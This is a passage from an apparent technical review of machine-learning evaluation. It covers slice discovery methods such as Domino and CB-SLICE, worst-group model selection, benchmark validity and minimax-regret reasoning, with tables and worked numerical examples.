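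A high γ favours slices with one type of error, such as false positives, and a low γ favours slices whose cases look alike. To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. For a slice of misclassified birds, the subtraction removes what is typical of birds and leaves what is unusual about the ones in the slice.

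The researchers built 1,235 test settings in which they knew the failing slice. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation that held elsewhere, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, the first phrase it chose to describe the slice was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

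These results are useful for a tool that suggests where to look, but most known failures still went undetected. For natural images with a broken correlation, Domino's clustering also did worse than a trivial baseline that sorts cases by true and predicted label. If a model relies on the sky to recognise birds, its false positives already consist largely of skies without birds, so clustering adds little.

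### Newer methods and their scores

The usual measure is precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten most typical cases that belong to the known failing group. On dcbench, a public benchmark of 886 settings from the Domino project, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that its method has higher precision than Domino and two other methods for all three types of slice.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) has the best results of that year. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes one predicted concept at a time to measure how much the label prediction changes, keeps the concepts with the largest effects, and clusters the model's errors by the model's confidence in those concepts. It describes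 these clusters, or slices, using the concepts that most affect which slice a case belongs to.

The table compares it with Domino on the same concept bottleneck models. "Top ten" is precision at 10, and "whole slice" is the share of cases in the slice that belong to the known group.

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
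| Waterbirds | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| CelebA | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (adding digits) | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

Precision at 10 can overstate how good a slice is. On Waterbirds, most of Domino's top ten cases belonged to the target group, but three quarters of the whole slice did not. The comparison also favours CB-SLICE to some extent, because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, and errors on these datasets are concentrated in the known groups. A slice that contains only errors has an accuracy of 0%, so it cannot show how often the model fails on that kind of case. To measure that, an evaluator must use the slice's description to collect similar cases that the model got right.

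The descriptions can help explain a model's errors. In one slice, the model mistook landbirds on water for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain these errors. But the method needs concept labels that cover the cause of the failure, and a developer with an ordinary network would first have to build a concept bottleneck model.

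There is still no agreed way to evaluate slice discovery. *HiBug2* (2025), a method that tags images and searches combinations of tags, attributes this to the lack of a complete list of a model's failures in real datasets. It also reports that fixing one slice improved accuracy on overlapping slices, so the number of slices is a poor count of distinct faults. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), precision at k measures whether a slice contains the right cases, but not whether the hypothesis about the failure is correct.

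Another option is to involve people earlier. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chose which toxicity classification errors an annotator should check for membership in a slice. On several slices, this method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

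Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people form correct hypotheses. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 slices for five types of object. Twenty slices came from Domino, 20 came from a rival method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, such as on "broccoli on pizza".

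The researchers then searched for new photographs that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on that type of object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses. The share of correct hypotheses was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

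Coherent slices were no more likely than slices in general to lead to a correct hypothesis. When a participant's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group even when the model does no worse on the group as a whole. Suppose a model misses 5% of stop signs in any weather, and the data include 1,000 photographs of stop signs in snow. The model will miss about 50 of these, and a slice containing 20 of the missed signs would look like convincing evidence of a problem with snow.

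People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three participants described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. A developer who relied on one person's description could collect the wrong data.

### Confirming a slice on new data

A search can describe a failing group correctly and still exaggerate its error rate. It keeps the slices that look worst, and some of them look bad by chance, just as the lowest of many group scores is too low on average. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show this effect with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, using 115 questions about long documents and 34 properties of the questions, such as topic. In one half of the data, only one property, a high density of names, stood out from what random shuffling would produce.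 Questions with that property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in that half, but only five points lower in the other.

SliceLine, an algorithm that searches combinations of properties, found slices of the same questions with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. But no individual property passed the researchers' checks. To pass, a difference had to stand out in one half of the data and reappear in the other half with the same sign and a size of at least 10 points.

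The checks confirm strong effects but can miss weaker ones. In a test where the model had to find codes in linked tables, it erred on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. The difference was 67 points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second. In simulated audits of similar size, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, so a slice that fails confirmation in a small audit may still be a real weakness. Their procedure also produced more false reports than a standard correction for multiple comparisons, so checking results on the second half of the data seems more valuable than their way of screening the first.

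Testing a slice on new data can still give a biased result, because Domino uses a case's label and prediction to assign it to a slice, even when the case is new. A new case that the model gets wrong is therefore more likely to be assigned to a slice of errors, and that slice will again have a high error rate even if its members have little else in common. The evaluator can avoid this by defining the slice by the input alone, for instance through a written description, before looking at the model's results on the new cases.

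### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

This problem affects a large clinical test of slice discovery. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect enlarged hearts, using a public collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They fitted a simplified version of Domino to the 22,263 validation images, using CLIP embeddings and the network's predictions but not the true labels. They then assigned the 22,281 test images to the resulting 15 slices and compared each slice with all the other test images, correcting for the number of tests.

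Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 slices, and from 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded information such as age, race and camera position. It differed significantly from accuracy on the rest of the data in 11 slices and 8 recorded groups. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that slice discovery exposes larger gaps than the usual analysis.

However, much of the extra gap comes from one slice. The network detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in it but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones. It predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in the slice, so its accuracy there is close to the precision of those predictions, about 61%. Sorting the images by prediction would have revealed the same gap. Without that slice, the lowest accuracy is 76%, only four points below the worst recorded group. Slices with mostly negative predictions have low sensitivity for a similar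 reason. The AUC, which does not depend on the decision threshold, differed significantly only in the slice of mostly positive predictions.

The researchers also looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common in each slice. Camera position and the presence of medical devices had the strongest associations, while race and sex had weak ones. Several slices remained partly or wholly unexplained. *Beyond Metadata* describes the same limitation in earlier discovery methods. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data produced different slices with gaps of similar size. Four of the 15 new slices were associated with lung diseases, compared with none of the original ones.

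The descriptions need the same caution as those in the study by Johnson and colleagues. In a slice where men and people with a high body mass index were common, the network detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics for manual review, but the network's sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for morbidly obese patients, about the same as for all patients. Neither characteristic alone explains the failure, and the paper does not report results for the combination.

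There is better evidence that the method can separate groups when the cause is visible. The researchers added two artificial marks to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, each of which appeared in 80% of positive and 20% of negative training images. The algorithm received no information about the marks but produced separate slices for all four combinations. In the real data, the researchers found many pacemakers in one of the worst slices. Retraining the network with group DRO on that slice raised balanced accuracy on 200 X-rays labelled for pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. The gain is encouraging, but an accuracy measured on 200 images has a standard error of about three points.

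### Prediction sets that miss the hard cases

Some models return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction can guarantee that the set contains the true label for, say, 90% of new cases. It scores every possible label and uses separate calibration data to find a threshold that admits about 90% of the true labels. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. But the 90% is an average over all cases. If 80% of cases are easy and their sets always contain the true label, the sets for the hard 20% can omit it half the time.

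Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (*Knowing what you know*, 2020) point out that standard conformal methods tend to cover easy cases more often than the target rate and hard cases less often. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input and still give useful prediction sets. Their method lets the threshold vary with the input, then adjusts all the thresholds by the same amount to restore the guarantee on average coverage.

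Cauchois and colleagues check whether coverage is even using worst-slice coverage, which applies the search for failing groups to prediction sets. A slab is the set of cases whose position v·x along a direction v in the input space lies between a and b. The score is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the cases. For each direction, the evaluator sorts the cases by position and finds the consecutive run with the lowest coverage. Cauchois and colleagues set δ to 0.2 and try 1,000 random directions.

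The minimum share plays the same role as α in the worst-subpopulation score, and the slabs limit which groups the search can choose. If the search could choose any 20% of the cases, the score would depend only on average coverage, like the tail average of single 0-1 losses. With slabs, the score is low only if the misses lie close together along some direction. As with any slice, the worst slab needs confirming on data not used to find it.

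A high score is weaker evidence when the inputs have many dimensions. In a space with 500 dimensions, even the closest of 1,000 random directions typically has a correlation of only about 0.15 with the direction along which the model fails, so the search can miss a badly covered group. An evaluator who suspects a cause, such as image brightness or a patient's age, should add the corresponding direction to the random ones.

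## Choosing between models by their worst group

Developers usually train several models, varying the settings and training method and saving copies (called checkpoints) during training. They then choose the one with the best score on validation data, a labelled set kept apart from the training and test data. If that score is average accuracy, the chosen model may fail on a small group even though one of the discarded models did not.

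To select a model by worst-group accuracy, the developer computes each candidate's worst-group accuracy on the validation data and keeps the candidate with the highest score. The developer uses the test data only to score the chosen model, because picking the best of many candidates inflates its validation score.

### The selection rule against the training method

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared seven training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each five times. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly and then trains a second one on data in which the cases the first model got wrong appear many times. Four others balance the data, either by drawing rare classes or groups more often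 (reweighting) or by discarding cases until all classes or groups are the same size (subsampling).

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data, averaged over the four datasets. The last column gives this accuracy minus the drop the researchers found when they selected models by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
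| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighted classes | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampled classes | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighted groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampled groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Standard training selected by its worst group did better than every other method selected by the average. The best and worst methods in the middle column are 10.9 points apart, while selecting by the average instead of the worst group lowered scores by 10.4 to 24.4 points.

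Subsampling the groups to equal size was nearly as good as group DRO, although it discards most of the data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so four equal groups leave 224 of the 4,795. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy when trained on those 224 images, compared with 87.1% for group DRO on the full set. Group DRO led overall because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and subsampling scored 68.9%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that words like "never" help to classify too few of the MultiNLI examples for such drastic balancing to be worthwhile.

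Some researchers have concluded that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it. Labeling only the validation set costs less, because validation sets are usually much smaller than training sets. CelebA, for example, has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images.

### Yang and colleagues' benchmark

Yang and colleagues asked whether choosing a model requires group labels. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 randomly chosen settings and reran the best one with three random seeds. They did this with group labels in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither.

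On six of the datasets, they also compared rules that use only the class labels to decide when to stop training. Each rule keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. A rule's shortfall is the difference, in points, between the worst-group test accuracy of that checkpoint and that of the best possible choice.

| Score used to choose the checkpoint | Mean cost, six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert (X-rays) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
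|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy instead of average accuracy therefore gained 13.2 points. Without group labels, the benchmark's best algorithm on these six datasets beat standard training by 8.9 points, so the stopping rule again mattered more than the algorithm.

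Choosing models by worst-class accuracy works well because many of the failures affect a whole class. On CheXpert, training on equal numbers from each class raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3% without using any other attribute. The rule is less reliable when the failing group is a small part of its class, as in CelebA, where using it reduced worst-group accuracy the most. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data, so a model can misclassify most of them and still have high accuracy on blond people.

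No algorithm helped with every kind of shift. Several improved results on the worst group when the training data contained a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little when some attribute values were rare, and not at all when some were missing from the training data. For example, retraining only the last layer on balanced data gained 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 on those with rare classes, but nothing on the other two kinds of dataset. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections gave consistent gains.

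### Precision can fall as the worst group improves

Yang and colleagues found that group-balanced accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy across their models, but on several datasets worst-class precision (the lowest precision for any class) fell as worst-group accuracy rose.

For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a developer can run the same classifier with a high or a low threshold for flagging a patient. For simplicity, the ill and the healthy are the only two groups.

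| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Ill and missed | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy and flagged | 20 | 90 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 880 | 810 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Worst-class precision | 75% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 94% | 90% |

The low threshold finds 30 more ill patients but also raises 70 more false alarms. Those false alarms lower accuracy among the 900 healthy patients by only eight points and do not affect accuracy among the ill. But precision is calculated over the flagged patients, who increase from 80 to 180, and half of those 180 are healthy.

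A classifier that separated the ill from the healthy better could improve both scores, so Yang and colleagues seem to overstate this trade-off when they call it fundamental. But among classifiers of similar quality, selecting by worst-group accuracy will tend to favour those that predict the rare class more readily, which may not suit a clinic with limited staff.

A combined score is only a partial safeguard. *Rank2Replace* (2026) selects models by the sum of balanced accuracy (the mean of the class accuracies) and macro F1 (the mean of the classes' F1 scores). In the example, the low threshold still scores higher, at 1.69 against 1.61, because it raises balanced accuracy by 11 points and lowers macro F1 by less than three.

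### Patient records

Better selection helps only if some candidate model does well in the worst group. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such models using three databases of medical records. They defined five prediction tasks, such as death in hospital among 212,140 inpatients, and grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared standard training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, several versions of group DRO, and selection by the worst group's loss or AUC.

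None of these consistently beat standard training, whether overall, in the worst group or in individual groups. For predicting death in hospital, selecting models by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC of 0.83 by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst group's AUC. It also made the predicted probabilities less accurate overall.

Another problem with selecting by the worst group's loss on such data is that the group with the highest loss may simply be the one in which death is most common. The groups' losses mostly followed their death rates, which ranged from 0.6% among patients aged 30–44 to 4.1% among those aged 75–89. Pfohl and colleagues tried a version of group DRO that adjusts for this, but it did not consistently help either. They suggest that improving predictions for these groups may require more data or a less noisy prediction problem.

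The hospital results give no evidence of a misleading feature, like the one in Waterbirds, that would explain the gaps between groups and that a model could learn to ignore.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Developers also choose training methods from published benchmarks, which often rank the methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the rankings in Yang and colleagues' results. DFR, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six kinds of surroundings.

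Part of this disagreement is probably noise. NICO++ has up to 360 groups for 17,483 test images. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, two methods had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% with no variation between runs, which suggests that the score depended on a handful of images. In those results, DFR was the best method on both datasets. *Rank2Replace* avoids very small groups on NICO++ by treating each type of surroundings in the test data as one group.

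Bell and colleagues propose three tests for benchmarks. The first two are that standard training must fail on the benchmark, measured by how much a standard model's accuracy varies between groups, and that the benchmark must separate good methods from bad ones, measured by how much worst-group accuracy varies between methods.

For the third test, a benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. Bell and colleagues measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation by

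K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | standard model) ]

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on rare groups. If K is high, training the model to rely less on the correlation makes it much better at predicting the worst group's labels. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The researchers then check whether each benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows.

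These are the results for six of the benchmarks. The first two columns of figures are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last is the drop in correlation per unit difference in K.

| Benchmark | Variation between groups | Variation between methods | Drop in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
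| MetaShift | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three tests. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check. Its photographs come from Asia and Europe, but the region is hard to recognise in them, so the dataset should fail a sound test.

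The conclusion about MultiNLI is less certain. MultiNLI is a text benchmark, and most of the others use images. The third test compares it with all the other benchmarks, even though Bell and colleagues note that values of K from a language model and an image network are not comparable.

They recommend that developers calculate K for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem. Choosing this way gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks and 72.3% for the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks. These differences are much smaller than those between selection rules, so a developer with limited time should probably work on the validation data rather than look for the ideal benchmark.

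### Selecting without group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to select a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* used worst-group accuracy to choose the checkpoint for every method it compared, including those that train without group labels. Several papers from 2026 try to select models without group labels.

The simplest approach is to choose by average accuracy on a better validation set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds this way, compared with 90.9% with group labels. But whoever built the Waterbirds validation set had to know the groups to make each kind of bird appear equally often on both backgrounds. The average on that set therefore already gives the rare combinations far more weight than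 they have in training.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the harder case where the validation data are scarce and contain the same strong correlation as the training data. They found too few minority cases to select or tune models reliably.

The model can also infer the groups itself. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to classify, then splits each class into an "easy" branch for the training cases the network got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. The network learns to assign new cases to these branches, and the selection score is the lowest validation accuracy among them.

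As training progressed, this score mostly rose and fell with the true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits with few eights. A standard model already recognises most of those eights, so its mistakes do not identify them. The method works best when the model learns the misleading feature first.

The score is also a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA it was about 70% when the true value was 86%. One likely reason is that all the cases in a branch have the same predicted class, so accuracy within a branch is the precision for that class.

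Methods like Just Train Twice look for minority cases among an early checkpoint's mistakes, and developers usually need group labels to choose that checkpoint. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, removes this choice by training the model to the end, altering every training image in a fixed way, and picking out the images whose predictions change. Most of these images go against the spurious correlation. Rebalancing the training data with them raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

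Even with group labels, the stage at which the developer ranks the candidates matters. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrain the last layer of each checkpoint on group-balanced validation data before comparing worst-group accuracies. On Waterbirds, four variants of their method were up to 12.2 points apart before retraining and 1.25 points apart after it, so the earlier ranking gave little information about the final models. However, they fit and rank the last layers on the same validation data, which could favour a checkpoint that overfits.

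When validation groups are small, choosing a model by its worst group can work less well than choosing by the average. In simulations, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning by worst-group loss helped with 26,000 training cases, but with 260 it sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss. Mussard and colleagues found something similar when there were many groups. In one of their settings, choosing by ordinary accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst group.

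Selection also cannot help when a method has produced no good candidates. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* chose one method's main setting by worst-group validation accuracy. The resulting model had the highest average accuracy of those compared, 89.9%, but only 18.5% accuracy on its worst group.

### A worked choice

Suppose that two candidates remain, and that the small group makes up 5% of cases.

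| | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the large group | 96% | 93% |
| Accuracy in the small group | 70% | 85% |
| Average accuracy | 94.7% | 92.6% |

Model T gains 15 points in the worst group and loses 2.1 on average. Over 10,000 cases, it makes 75 fewer mistakes in the small group and 285 more in the large one, or 3.8 extra mistakes for each one avoided. If the mix of cases stays the same, T is the better choice only when a mistake in the small group does more than 3.8 times as much harm as one in the large group. That could be true if the small group consists of patients whose disease is fatal without treatment, but it is unlikely if both groups are shoppers who see the wrong advertisement.

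If all mistakes are equally harmful but the mix may change, the developer can calculate the share of the small group at which the two averages are equal:

loss in the large group / (loss in the large group + gain in the small group) = 3 / (3 + 15) = 1/6

T has the higher average whenever the small group makes up more than about 17% of cases. A developer who doesn't know the future mix of groups might compare the largest possible regret from each choice. Choosing T loses at most 3 points of accuracy, when the small group disappears, while choosing S can lose 15, when only the small group remains.

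Some developers build such a compromise into the selection rule. *SpurCon* (2026), which trains models on skin images, favours settings with high worst-group accuracy, competitive average accuracy and little variation in results between random seeds.

The calculation depends on how accurately the developer can estimate performance on the small group. If the validation data contain 40 of its members, S is right on 28 and T on 34, so the 15-point gain comes from a difference of six cases. If the true gain were five points, T would be the better choice only if the small group made up more than 37.5% of cases, or if mistakes on it were more than 11 times as harmful as mistakes on other cases. Before giving up two points of average accuracy, the developer should label more cases from the small group and compare the models again.

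## Deciding what a low group score means

Choosing a model by its worst group helps only if a better model could raise that group's score. A low score may mean that the model is bad for the group, but the group's outcomes may also be harder to predict, or its labels may be noisier or measured differently. (If the group has few test cases, the cause may simply be chance.)

Suppose that a developer knows the lowest error that any model could reach in each of two groups.

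| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's error | 31% | 15% |
| Lowest achievable error | 30% | 2% |
| Regret | 1 point | 13 points |

Regret is the model's risk minus the lowest achievable risk. A developer using worst-case risk would work on group A, where error can fall by at most one point, while one using worst-case regret would work on group B, where most of the mistakes are avoidable. Training to minimize the worst group's error would not address group B's avoidable mistakes. Group A's error can never fall below 30%, so reducing group B's 15% error would not improve the training objective.

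### Hard outcomes and noisy labels

The hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues used in 2021, in which death rates ranged from 0.6% to 4.1% across age groups, show how much the difficulty of a group can affect its score. Imagine a model that ignores everything about a patient except age group and predicts the group's death rate p for everyone. Its mean cross-entropy loss is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

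The baseline loss is 0.037 for the group with the lowest death rate and 0.17 for the group with the highest, which is more than four times as high even before the model uses any medical records. One of the training methods in that study subtracts this baseline from each group's loss. The baseline is easy to calculate, but it describes a model with almost no information, so it doesn't show how low the loss could go.

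Noisy labels can produce the same score as hard outcomes. If a share ν of a group's labels are wrong at random, and the model's true error is e, the measured error is

ν + e(1 − 2ν)

Suppose that the outcomes in group A are perfectly predictable but 30% of the labels are wrong. The lowest measured error is then 30%, as in the table, and a measured error of 31% corresponds to a true error of only 2.5%. The test score would be the same if the labels were correct and the model were wrong 31% of the time. A second set of labels can help tell these cases apart. Two independent annotators who are each wrong on 30% of cases would disagree on 42% of them, whereas careful annotators should rarely disagree about an outcome that is merely hard to predict in advance.

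Systematic mismeasurement is harder to detect, because it can make a bad model look good. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of systems that choose patients for extra care by using past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so a model can predict their costs accurately and still underestimate their needs. Regret doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model with the lowest error on the recorded costs also underestimates those needs.

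### Minimising the largest regret

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) calls this quantity "loss" because the word "regret" seemed too emotional. He illustrates the idea with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective.

Someone who chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome will throw the ladder away, and no test can change that decision. Suppose a free test is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, a person who uses it only when it passes can expect to lose 1.45 units on average, which is worse than the certain loss of 1 from throwing it away. Savage thought it absurd for a decision rule to ignore all evidence in this way.

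Regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice in the same state. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Following the test has an expected regret of 0.1 if the ladder is sound and 0.45 if it is defective. Both are much lower than the maximum regret of 2 from throwing away every ladder, so the test now affects the choice.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply the idea to predictive models. For a model f, a distribution P and a reference class F of models,

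regret of f under P = R_P(f) − minimum over f′ in F of R_P(f′)

where R_P is the risk under P. They choose the model whose highest regret over the family of distributions is lowest.

In their main example, one data source always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are only two models. One always predicts 0.3 and the other always predicts 0.6. The loss is squared error.

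| Prediction | Risk, constant source | Risk, random source | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

No prediction can get the risk on the random source below 0.25. Choosing by worst-case risk lowers the risk on that source by 0.03 but raises it by 0.21 on the source that is easy to predict.

Regret can also be easier to estimate than risk, because much of the noise affects both models and cancels when we subtract their losses. Suppose we test the model and its best rival on the same 1,000 cases from group A, and on 50 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error is about 1.5 points for the model's error rate, but only 0.7 points for the difference between the two models' error rates.

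### The best achievable error is an estimate

In practice, the developer has to estimate figures like the 30% and 2%. The usual approach would be to train many models, find the one with the lowest error in each group, and score it again on new data, because the lowest of many noisy scores is too low. A better model may still exist, so apart from sampling noise, the true regret is at least as large as the estimate and can be much larger. A small group may not have enough data to train a good model of its own, and the developer may then mistake a fixable weakness for a hard problem.

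The answer also depends on which models are in the reference class. If the class contains only linear models and the group's outcomes follow a curve, the best linear model has zero regret however badly it predicts. The recorded features matter too. In the earlier census example, some of the errors in Puerto Rico would have looked irreducible without the feature for English proficiency.

Another difficulty is that adding a useless model to the class can change which of the others is chosen. This follows from a second example by Agarwal and Zhang, given here with round error rates:

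| Model | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Worst regret, G and H only | Worst regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% | 100% | | 60 points |
| G | 50% | 90% | 50 points | **50 points** |
| H | 51% | 40% | **1 point** | 51 points |

H is the obvious choice between G and H. Adding F to the class gives H a regret of 51 points in group 1, so G has a slightly lower worst-case regret. Yet nobody would deploy F, which is always wrong in group 2. Agarwal and Zhang say that H is arguably the right choice, and minimizing worst-case risk selects H with or without F in the class.

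Savage knew from the statistician Herman Chernoff that adding an option can change which of the existing options minimax regret favors. He compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese, and concluded that minimax regret is a rule of thumb that does not identify the best option. For model evaluation, a sensible precaution is to fix the reference class in advance and include only models that someone would be willing to use.

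### Why an ideal model scores differently by group

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider a model that cannot be improved because it gives the true probability of the outcome for each case, given the available inputs. They show that even this model will generally have different scores in different groups, however large and representative the data are.

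Suppose a model predicts complications after surgery. Severe cases have a 60% chance of a complication and mild cases have a 5% chance, regardless of age. The model estimates these probabilities correctly and flags every severe case. Among older patients, 80% are severe cases, compared with 20% of younger ones.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 88% |
| Share of complications flagged | 98% | 75% |
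| Share of uncomplicated cases flagged | 63% | 10% |
| Share of flagged cases with a complication | 60% | 60% |

The model makes the same prediction for any two patients with the same severity, and nobody could predict better from severity alone. But it is less accurate for older patients and gives them far more false alarms, while younger patients are more likely to have a complication that the model misses. An evaluator could call either group worse off, depending on the metric.

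Pfohl and colleagues therefore argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They assume that accurate prediction benefits the people in every group, an assumption that is reasonable for many medical decisions but not for every use of a model.

### Comparing groups with the same mix of cases

To test whether a different mix of cases explains a gap in scores, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble one group, then compare the model's score on the reweighted population with its score in that group. They use a separate model to estimate the probability that someone with given characteristics belongs to the group, and weight each case by that probability.

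In the surgery example, half the patients are older, and older patients make up 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases. Weighting severe cases by 0.8 and mild cases by 0.2 gives a population with 80% severe cases. The model's error in that population is 33%, the same as among older patients, so severity explains the entire gap.

Now suppose that severe cases have only a 50% chance of a complication if the patient is older, but the model still predicts 60%. The error among older patients rises to 41%. The error in the reweighted population is 39.4%, which leaves a gap of 1.6 points that severity does not explain. This gap is small partly because most of the severe cases in the reweighted population are older patients. Reweighting only the younger patients to match the older ones would give an error of 33% and a gap of eight points. Pfohl and colleagues chose to reweight both groups together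 because reweighting only one to match the other can give a few cases very large weights when the groups differ a lot.

Which characteristic to hold equal depends on how the groups differ:

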